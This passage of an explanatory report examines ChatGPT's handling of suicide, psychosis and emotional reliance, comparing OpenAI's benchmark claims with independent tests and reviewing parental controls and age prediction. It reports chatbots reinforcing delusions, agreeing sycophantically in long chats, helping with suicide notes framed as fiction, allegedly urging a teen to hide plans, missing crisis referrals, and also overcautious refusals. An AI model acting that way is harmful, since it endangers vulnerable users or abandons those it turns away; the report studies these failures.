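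ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent came to about 1.2 million people. This count leaves out anyone who only hinted, and it may include some people who were writing fiction or testing how the chatbot would react. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because many of these people would have been in the same state without it.

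Finding those 1.2 million people is much harder than estimating how many there are. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 798.8 million users. It would correctly flag 1.14 million people, miss 60,000, and wrongly flag about 8 million, so about one in eight flagged users would be at risk. For half of the flagged users to be at risk, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 700 of the users who aren't.

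False alarms also make the estimate very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. In this example the classifier flags 1.14% of all users, nearly eight times the true rate, so the company has to subtract the false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is really 1% but the company believes it is 0.9%, it will report that 0.26% of users are at risk. If it believes the rate is 1.1%, it will report 0.04%. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. It gave neither its classifiers' error rates nor a range for its estimates, so 0.15% is best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

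### What the clinicians did

OpenAI asked clinicians from its Global Physician Network to review its definitions. The network is a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and it is separate from the eight-member Expert Council that the company set up the same month. More than 170 network members, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, helped with the research over several months.

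According to OpenAI, each of the 170 did at least one of the following: writing ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI did not say how many did each task, so the number could include people who graded hundreds of answers and people who joined a couple of calls.

A developer can train a model to imitate clinicians' ideal answers directly, or use those answers to build an automated grader that scores the model's own attempts, so that training rewards the better ones. OpenAI did not specify which method it used. It wrote that its taxonomies help it both teach the model and track its performance. Using the same taxonomies for both is efficient, but if a taxonomy contains a mistake, the test will share it and won't reveal it.

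### Measuring again

To check the results, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT gave undesired answers in real conversations, had clinicians compare more than 1,800 answers from different models, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each subject.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
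| Fall in undesired answers as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August's GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October's GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

OpenAI's headline claim, that undesired answers fell by 65 to 80%, comes from the first row. The figure is relative, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If ChatGPT had been giving undesired answers in 10% of these conversations, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%. OpenAI also counts any answer that does not fully comply with the taxonomy as "undesired", so the term could cover both dangerous replies and clumsy ones.

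The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, explains that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. An old model will score badly on a test made of questions it got wrong, so almost any change will look like progress. On two other self-harm tests, which OpenAI already had when it launched the August model, scores rose less, from 87.4% to 93.3% on suicidal intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for instructions.

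Clinicians also found a smaller improvement than the automated grader's scores showed. On psychosis and mania, those scores imply that bad answers fell by nearly 90% within two months. Clinicians found 39% fewer bad answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than August's GPT-5. The clinicians and the grader judged different conversations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the clinicians' figure is probably the better guide to how a professional would see the change.

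### Hotlines, routing and other product measures

OpenAI also changed parts of ChatGPT other than the model. By October 2025, it had introduced some of the measures it had discussed in August, while others were still plans.

| Measure | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline messages | ChatGPT refers the user to a crisis line | In use, and expanded by October 2025 |
| Routing | A sensitive message goes to a different model | In testing from September 2025, in use by October |
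| Break reminders | ChatGPT suggests a pause during a long session | In use |
| Safety summaries | Warning signs from earlier chats carry over into later ones | Announced in May 2026, for self-harm and harm to others |
| Contacting a trusted person | ChatGPT reaches someone the user has chosen in advance | A plan in August 2025, and not among the measures announced that October |
| Referral to emergency services | Human reviewers can alert the police | Only for threats to other people, as of August 2025 |

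Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts.

Routing was the most contentious of these measures. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Some GPT-4o users reacted strongly when ChatGPT began switching models mid-chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system routes each message separately, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask.

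Routing only helps if the second model is better than the first. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 68.4% on the company's mental health test, compared with 88.3% for the faster GPT-5.1 Instant. The scores show that more reasoning did not automatically produce safer answers to someone with delusions, but they don't establish which model the router was using that autumn.

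The false-alarm calculation helps explain why OpenAI adopted some measures sooner than others. If seven of every eight flagged users are not at risk, a hotline message briefly irritates those seven, but automatic calls to the police would needlessly send officers to 8 million people a week. Human reviewers could filter out the false alarms only by reading an enormous number of intimate conversations.

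### Why long conversations weaken safeguards

A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has spent three hours agreeing with a user and adopting their vocabulary, another agreeable reply is the most natural continuation. Safety training works against this, but developers can't train on every three-hour conversation, and short examples are much easier to write and grade. In a very long chat, the model may also lose access to the earliest messages, which may include a disclosure from the first evening.

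A user can also approach a dangerous subject so gradually that a classifier scoring each message separately would flag none of them. Longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one violation.

For the October update, OpenAI built a new test from long conversations that it expected to go wrong and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It did not say how long the conversations were, or whether the figure referred to replies or to whole conversations. At 95% per reply, again assuming independence, 40% of conversations with ten replies would contain a failure, compared with 5% if the figure referred to whole conversations.

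The safety summaries of May 2026 address a related problem: a user may mention a plan in one chat and ask an apparently innocent question in a new chat days later. OpenAI found in internal testing that the summaries made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday chats. They require the company to keep a record of users' moments of crisis, which some people would prefer it not to keep.

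### What independent tests found

Most outside research on the models of 2025 was discouraging. Sentio's *Original Research* compared leading models that year and concluded that none met basic clinical safety standards in high-risk situations. Moen (2026) summarised several published tests in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, which appeared on a wellbeing app's website. In one, none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for a crisis response. In another, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only four of 14 written cases of suicidal thinking.

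The tests have since become larger and more realistic. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and co-authors (2026) collected more than 2,000 user inputs from 12 public datasets and defined six categories of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts. Single inputs can't reveal failures that develop over a long conversation, so other researchers simulate whole exchanges. In VERA-MH, a suicide-risk test from the mental health company Spring Health and Yale University, one chatbot plays a user with a particular history and way of disclosing it. The researchers then have the conversation judged against clinical criteria and rate the model (Belli and Chekroud, 2026).

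Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest independent test on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users and 77 versions of models from eight developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours, and automated judges checked the transcripts for them. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

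The models' remaining failures mostly came when a user framed the situation as a practical task. Many would help with a story about suicide, or even a farewell note, despite details suggesting that the user was writing about themselves. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios, which reported the results in *Study* (2026).

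Transluce worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied anonymised information about how people use their chatbots. This made the simulations more realistic but left the researchers somewhat dependent on the companies they were testing. Transluce published the transcripts, the judging results and a template of its legal agreements so that others can check the work. The comparison with GPT-4o is also limited because Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, without whatever safeguards the consumer apps had.

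Those safeguards may not have added much. When Transluce compared current models in the two settings, the consumer chatbots were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. If that result holds up, most of the progress since GPT-4o has come from training the model rather than from the safeguards around it.

Scale AI's DistressBench, published in October 2026, produced a worse result. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google failed to refer users to a crisis resource in about 35% of test conversations, even though they had recognised the distress. The headline is wrong because the figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots. The problem was worst in longer exchanges, where the models offered sympathy instead of a referral.

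Much of the gap between these results and OpenAI's scores of over 90% comes from what each test counts. OpenAI's main measure checks that the model produced nothing its policies forbid, so a kind reply with no hotline number might well pass. Scale AI would count a conversation made of such replies as a failure. It also matters whether a test scores single replies or whole conversations. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, roughly half of them from the chatbot. If failures were independent, a model that complied in 98% of its replies would still fail at least once in about 18% of conversations of that length.

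### Later system cards

In November 2025, starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than October's GPT-5 on both, at 88.3% against 92.6% on mental health and 94.5% against 97.6% on emotional reliance. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had improved particularly on suicide and self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. That was true of the Thinking version. The Instant version rose to 99.5% on mental health but fell slightly on emotional reliance, to 93.8%.

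OpenAI later added a more demanding kind of test, meant to catch problems that may emerge only over a long exchange. A simulated user adapts to the model's replies and tries to draw out a bad one. The score is the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, gives these results:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
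|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test, where the share of bad replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released it anyway, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model on real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

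In April 2025 OpenAI had also released a model because the figures from real users looked good, despite a warning from another source. This time the company at least counted bad answers instead of measuring which version people preferred, and it published the unfavourable score. But conversations about suicide are rare, and ones that go badly are rarer, so an experiment on real users can easily miss a change that a deliberately difficult test would detect. OpenAI cautions that error rates on the difficult test do not represent ordinary use.

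The GPT-6 system cards focus more on hidden risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which only the conversation as a whole reveals that the user may intend self-harm. The company also ran these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several chats. It reported significant gains on all of these tests, and results at least as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's on all its safety evaluations.

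In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, kept the simulated conversations and added MentalHealthBench, a broader benchmark that OpenAI had released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, puts assessments of biological weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement directly after the section on internal deployment, where the Astra card had its tests of everyday answers. The order of a report is weak evidence of a company's priorities, but it reflects how many kinds of safety now have to fit in one document.

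### When a refusal or a referral does harm

Clinicians do not always agree on the best answer. Two of OpenAI's experts judging whether the same answer was desirable agreed 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement could be chance. If each clinician approved of half the answers at random, two would agree 50% of the time. If each approved of 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, which is close to the 71% OpenAI reported. A 97% score on OpenAI's automated test therefore measures how well a model complies with OpenAI's guide, not how many psychiatrists would approve of its answers.

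OpenAI did not publish the answers its experts disagreed on, but psychiatrists could easily disagree about its own example of the user who fears aircraft. One might approve of the flat statement that no aircraft can insert thoughts, since the user needs firm grounding in reality. Another might worry that contradicting a delusion so early will lose the user's trust. The closing question keeps a frightened person talking until help arrives, but it also prolongs a conversation that may be part of the problem.

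One reason to refer suicidal users to a human quickly is that a human may be able to see them, visit them or stay with them, which a chatbot can't do. But many people who think about suicide are in no immediate danger, and someone who has just admitted it for the first time may take a hotline number as a polite way of ending the conversation. If they already distrust hotlines, they may stop disclosing anything. Refusing to discuss suicide at all is riskier still, because it can leave someone alone or send them to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Sentio found in a survey that nearly half of people with a mental health diagnosis who use language models turn to them for mental health support, so refusing too often could do considerable harm.

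Transluce classed requests for creative writing about suicide as a grey area. A bereaved parent may need to write about a suicide, but a teenager making a similar request may be rehearsing their own. A model could fail the parent by refusing or endanger the teenager by helping.

OpenAI has also started to measure the harm of excessive caution. It reported that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgemental caveats. It also built MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark, with help from more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for concentrating on emergencies and applying broad, predefined criteria. The new benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, from everyday worries to emergencies, and 5,262 weighted criteria, according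 to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). With about four criteria per conversation, a referral can be judged right in one case and wrong in another.

OpenAI still chose the experts and designed the benchmark it now uses to score its own models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It takes the mental health conversations from HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, adds clinician review, and uses models from more than one company as judges.

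## Parental controls and the teen version of ChatGPT

On 29 September 2025, four days before it updated GPT-5, OpenAI released parental controls that let a parent limit a child's use of ChatGPT and receive an alert in a crisis. Retraining can improve what ChatGPT writes to a suicidal teenager, but it doesn't alert an adult. The controls help only families that set them up. In August 2026, OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, which applies many protections to younger users automatically, though alerts still go only to parents who have linked their accounts.

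### Linking accounts and choosing settings

To link their ChatGPT accounts, either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Either can end the link at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

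Linking automatically adds limits on graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Most of the other settings do nothing until the parent changes them:

| Setting | When the accounts are first linked | What the parent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sensitive content | On | Nothing, but can switch them off |
| Safety alerts | On | Nothing, but can change how they arrive |
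| Use of chats to train OpenAI's models | On | Switch it off to opt out |
| Memory of earlier chats | On in most places | Switch it off |
| Voice and image generation | On | Switch them off |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off | Choose the times |
| Study Mode, which gives hints instead of answers | Off | Switch it on, or schedule it |

When a parent links their account to a teenager's and changes no settings, the content limits and alerts are on, but the teenager can still use ChatGPT at any hour. SB 1119's default limits on time and memory take effect in July 2027, so OpenAI will have to change some of these defaults in California.

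Memory is the hardest setting for parents to decide on. It can encourage a false sense of intimacy, but it may also help ChatGPT notice distress that builds up over several chats. Common Sense Media, which advised OpenAI on the controls, suggested leaving memory on because it may help detect distress and because it helps with schoolwork, according to Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls*. Robbie Torney, who runs the nonprofit's AI programmes, accepted that reasonable parents might turn it off.

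OpenAI warns that a change to parental controls may apply only to new conversations. If a parent changes a setting because of a troubling chat, that chat may continue under the old setting.

The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the original controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu reported delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content, and weaknesses involving age checks and purchases within chats.

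### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI's automated systems look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm and pass possible cases to a small team of specially trained reviewers. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. When the controls came out, Consumer Reports told parents to expect an alert "within hours". OpenAI has not published how long alerts take.

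The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest where to find support. It does not include any of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript afterwards, so a parent who learns that something may be seriously wrong has to ask the teenager for details.

False alarms are the main reason to involve human reviewers. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of all users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the same were true of a million teenagers with linked accounts, 1,500 of them would show such signs. A classifier that caught 95% of those 1,500 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other teenagers would send reviewers about 11,400 cases, mostly false alarms. If the reviewers approved 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, OpenAI would send about 1,780 alerts. About 28% of those alerts would be mistaken, and about 220 teenagers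 at risk would be missed.

Those error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no danger and said it preferred that to staying silent.

When the controls launched, OpenAI was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services. It gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent. On its current help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves if someone may be in immediate danger, but does not explain when it would contact them itself.

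OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In July 2026 it began to tell parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to *隆重介紹家長控制* (2025), an updated edition of its launch announcement. It does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, games, political discussion or general anger. In August it added alerts about possible eating disorders, which human reviewers check before they go to parents, as with self-harm alerts. These cover ordinary chats but not Work, ChatGPT's tool for longer tasks, or Codex, its programming tool.

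Alerts stop if the parent or the teen unlinks the accounts, or when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older. Adult users can name one Trusted Contact, whom OpenAI may notify if it detects a serious concern about suicide. The company had described a similar idea in August 2025, on the day the Raines sued.

### The rules for answering teenagers

Parental controls do not determine how ChatGPT should talk to a 14-year-old about, say, dieting. OpenAI addressed this on 18 December 2025 by adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

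- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage relationships and sources of help offline
- treat teenagers like teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults
- set clear expectations

The model should take extra care with suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, explicit material, dangerous activities and substances, body image and eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The rule on secrets addresses one of the Raines' central allegations, that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his intentions from his family. If a teenager is in imminent danger, the model should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

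These commitments can conflict. A 16-year-old who wants to talk about a break-up, but not with a parent, may feel patronised if ChatGPT keeps suggesting that they talk to one. Putting safety first resolves the conflict when the teenager is in danger, but most break-ups aren't dangerous, and the model has to identify the ones that might be.

The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said trusted adults should thoroughly supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them. Parents will find this supervision difficult because the controls never show them a conversation, so they have to rely heavily on what their children choose to tell them.

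OpenAI tightened the rules in August 2026. ChatGPT should no longer use romantic language with anyone under 18, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The revised text, quoted in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, also bars the model from implying that it has a body and from taking part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is mild. Several of these rules match what SB 1119 will require.

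In November 2025, OpenAI also published the Teen Safety Blueprint, which it hoped lawmakers would use to draft standards for teenagers' use of AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025). States were considering AI safety laws, and US senators had introduced a bill to ban chatbots for minors. The blueprint offered lawmakers a model based on safeguards OpenAI was already building, which allowed the company to argue for regulating teenagers' access instead of ending it. OpenAI made much the same argument for SB 1119 the following summer.

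### What ChatGPT for Teens changed

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens worldwide on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT turns these on for users who give an age between 13 and 17 and for accounts that the company's age-prediction system estimates belong to someone under 18.

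The content limits apply to these accounts by default. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks, identifies itself as AI, and warns them before they upload some kinds of images. If a student seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, it may suggest Study Mode. ChatGPT also offers quizzes and visual explanations, and lets teenagers choose an accent colour and a voice.

The teen version of ChatGPT combined existing measures with new ones. By December 2025, OpenAI was already applying content protections to users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up, whether or not they had linked a parent's account.

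Parents gained alerts about eating disorders and a setting called Study Hours, which starts new chats in Study Mode at chosen times. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a teenager with no linked parent still gets the default protections, but nobody receives alerts, and the teenager has to set any quiet hours alone.

O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, said the protections are part of the baseline experience and that users cannot turn them off. Teenagers cannot, but a parent whose account is linked to theirs may be able to switch off the limits on sensitive content. OpenAI says its other protections for teenagers stay in place when a parent does this.

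Within a week of the launch, TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) pointed out that parents could not read chats, that age prediction could be wrong, and that no content filter could guarantee an appropriate answer. OpenAI had already acknowledged each of these limits.

### The October 2026 test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, using accounts registered to teenagers. It first tested the chatbot in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the launch. In October it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could make it safe.

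*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and that it refused explicit sexual role-play. It was worse at recognising when a teenager needed outside help. After the launch, it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. It fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms. Despite the new rules, it also still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person.

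Most worryingly, no parent received an alert when testers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's to discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly, in some cases for up to an hour. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute concluded that alerts probably depend on an account's history rather than on how severe a teenager's messages are.

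OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. This delay could explain the results as well as the institute's theory does. Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had also been linked for longer, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. The institute could find out by linking a new account, waiting two days and then starting a worrying conversation.

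The delay matters even if OpenAI is right, because a parent is especially likely to set up the controls on the evening they become frightened for their child, and alerts may not work that evening. OpenAI's help page mentions a wait of up to a few hours, but a parent in a hurry could easily miss it.

On missed referrals, OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed that ChatGPT was displaying hotline information to under-18s more often than before. This is consistent with the institute's finding, because ChatGPT could show the information more often and still fail to show it to a quarter of the teenagers who needed it.

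The two sides also disagree about the purpose of Study Hours. The institute counted it as a failure that students could leave Study Mode during the hours their parents had set. OpenAI answered that it had designed Study Hours to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts, and its help page states that the setting doesn't block access. Parents could still reasonably expect Study Mode to stay on during the hours they set.

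ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. It had also partnered with OpenAI on the ballot campaign earlier that year. Those ties might have tempted it to be lenient, which makes its harsh verdict somewhat more credible.

### How many families use the controls

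OpenAI has not published how many families have linked accounts, how many alerts it has sent, or how many were mistaken. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the number of linked accounts, the speed of alerts and the rate of missed alerts among the things outsiders could not find out. OpenAI's system cards have begun to include tests of how its models answer under-18s, but these tests do not cover the alerts.

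The nearest comparison is Snapchat. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them had linked their accounts to a parent's. That is 2%, about a year and a half after Snapchat introduced the feature. ChatGPT's controls may have spread faster because of the publicity around the Raine case. But if OpenAI's rate were similar, even a perfect alert system would not help 98% of teenagers in crisis, assuming they were as likely as other teenagers to have a linked parent.

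OpenAI could publish how many accounts are linked and how many alerts it sends without revealing anything about an individual. The share of mistaken alerts would be harder to measure, because the company would have to ask parents or teenagers afterwards whether the danger had been real, and some would not know or would not say.

### Who carries the burden

Emily Cherkin, a school technology campaigner and parent of two teenagers, told Consumer Reports that OpenAI should have removed the risk itself and that "any illusion of control still puts the burden on parents." Other experts told the magazine that a determined teenager could get around the parental controls. Stephen Balkam, founder of the Family Online Safety Institute, called OpenAI's approach "retrofitting".

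ChatGPT for Teens is OpenAI's best answer to this objection, because its main protections no longer depend on a parent acting. Alerts inevitably involve a parent, but the company could do more on its own. Torney suggested blocking younger users from emotional-support conversations. That would relieve parents of one worry but also turn away teenagers who have nobody else to talk to.

Some critics also want parents to do more. Tom Siegel, who heads the Youth AI Safety Institute, advised parents to talk seriously with their children about AI and find them other sources of support. Families with little time or little understanding of chatbots will find that difficult, even if OpenAI designs its settings well.

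### Privacy and unsafe homes

A teenager may confide in ChatGPT because their parents won't find out. If their accounts are linked, however, OpenAI staff may review what the teenager wrote and alert a parent. Knowing this, some teenagers will say less, and those who most want to hide a crisis may refuse to link accounts at all. The alerts would then mainly cover teenagers whose parents already had a fair idea of how they were.

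OpenAI replies that parents never see the conversations, that it shares only the information needed to protect the teenager, and that alerts are for serious situations. The teenager also has to accept the link and can end it later, though this consent means less when a parent pressures a 13-year-old to accept.

Privacy matters most when the parent is the cause of the distress. If a teenager whose father beats him tells ChatGPT that he wants to die, the father could receive an alert. The alert would not quote the conversation, but even a brief notice about self-harm might lead an abusive parent to demand the phone or punish the child for talking. Unlinking the accounts beforehand is also risky, because OpenAI notifies the parent.

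Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its current help page addresses this danger or describes an exception for it. Reviewers may well withhold an alert if the teenager mentions violence at home, since the help page says only that OpenAI "may" notify a parent. But many abused children don't mention it, and reviewers then have no way to take it into account.

Once SB 1119 requires companies to withhold alerts that would endanger a child, OpenAI will need a rule for how much evidence of abuse justifies withholding one. If reviewers withhold an alert whenever a teenager complains about a parent, they will miss many who need help, because suicidal teenagers with caring parents complain about them too. If reviewers wait for an explicit account of violence, some alerts will go to abusers. When they can't tell whether an alert would endanger the child, they can use the law's other option, which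 is to connect the child directly to a crisis helpline.

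## Predicting which users are under 18

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers depend on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers. A 15-year-old who enters a false date of birth at sign-up gets the adult version unless the company notices. Since January 2026, OpenAI has looked for such accounts using age prediction, which estimates from an account's behaviour whether its user is under 18. It also offers age verification, mainly so that adults can correct a wrong estimate by providing evidence of their age, such as a selfie or an identity document.

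### Altman's three principles

OpenAI announced its plans on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued. The same day, Altman (2025) acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company's principles conflicted and explained how it would choose between them. People tell AI things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, so he wanted their chats to have similar legal protection. He also wanted adults to be free to use ChatGPT as they liked within broad limits, including for help with a story that depicts a suicide.

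For teenagers, Altman put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them even for a piece of fiction. But to apply different rules to teenagers, OpenAI has to sort all its users by age, which reduces adults' privacy too. Altman wrote that the company might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries. He called this "a privacy compromise for adults" and considered it worthwhile.

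Sorting users by age affected police referrals as well as content. OpenAI's policy had been not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but under the September plan it might do so in rare cases when a user under 18 was in acute distress. An adult whom the system mistook for a teenager could therefore be referred too.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. Until its own system was ready, the company recommended parental controls as the most reliable tool for families.

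### How the system works

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the main signals:

- the age the user gave
- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the user is typically active
- patterns of use over time

The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses.

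None of these signals proves much by itself. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* contrasts a new account that discusses homework and video games in the evening with a three-year-old account that asks about tax at ten in the morning. The new account probably belongs to someone younger, but it could belong to a teacher or a parent helping with algebra. The system combines many weak signals into one estimate, and OpenAI refines the system as the company learns which signals improve accuracy.

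OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Since August 2026, that experience has been ChatGPT for Teens. Age estimates can change, so the system may move an account to the teen version even if OpenAI has long treated it as an adult's. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can keep using the teen version without verifying.

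Adults who want the restrictions lifted can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. OpenAI described this as a selfie check when it introduced the system, but Persona may now ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. After someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

### The delay in Europe

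In January OpenAI wrote that age prediction would reach the European Union "in the coming weeks", after it had taken account of regional requirements. Notebookcheck found the same promise still on OpenAI's help page on 18 August. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* also said the system would arrive soon.

By November OpenAI had removed the promise from the help page, which now has instructions for Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document. According to the page, Italians who verify their age are exempt from age prediction. They wouldn't need an exemption if OpenAI didn't predict ages there, so the European rollout has probably begun, but the page gives no starting date.

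OpenAI did not say which regional requirements had delayed it. One likely candidate is European data protection law, which gives people a right to object to some kinds of profiling. The help page includes an email address for objections to age prediction.

European regulators have since given OpenAI another reason to hurry. On 31 August 2026 the EU made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to the strictest tier of its Digital Services Act, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI has four months to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to users' wellbeing. OpenAI would find it awkward to explain to regulators why European teenagers lacked a protection it has offered American teenagers since January.

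### Choosing a threshold

As with a classifier for suicide risk, OpenAI has to choose a threshold, here the score at which it puts an account into the teen version. Raising the threshold means fewer adults are treated as minors but more minors are treated as adults. OpenAI's promise to play it safe when in doubt doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to put an account into the teen version.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* both repeated the figure. With roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, that rate would mean about 12 million minors classed as adults. OpenAI's plan to allow erotic chats for adults relied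 on the system to keep minors out. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

The 12 million figure may overstate how many minors were using the adult version. Teenagers who give their true age get the protections automatically, so age prediction matters mostly for those who claim to be adults. Neither Engadget nor The Decoder specifies whether the 12% refers to all minors or only to that group.

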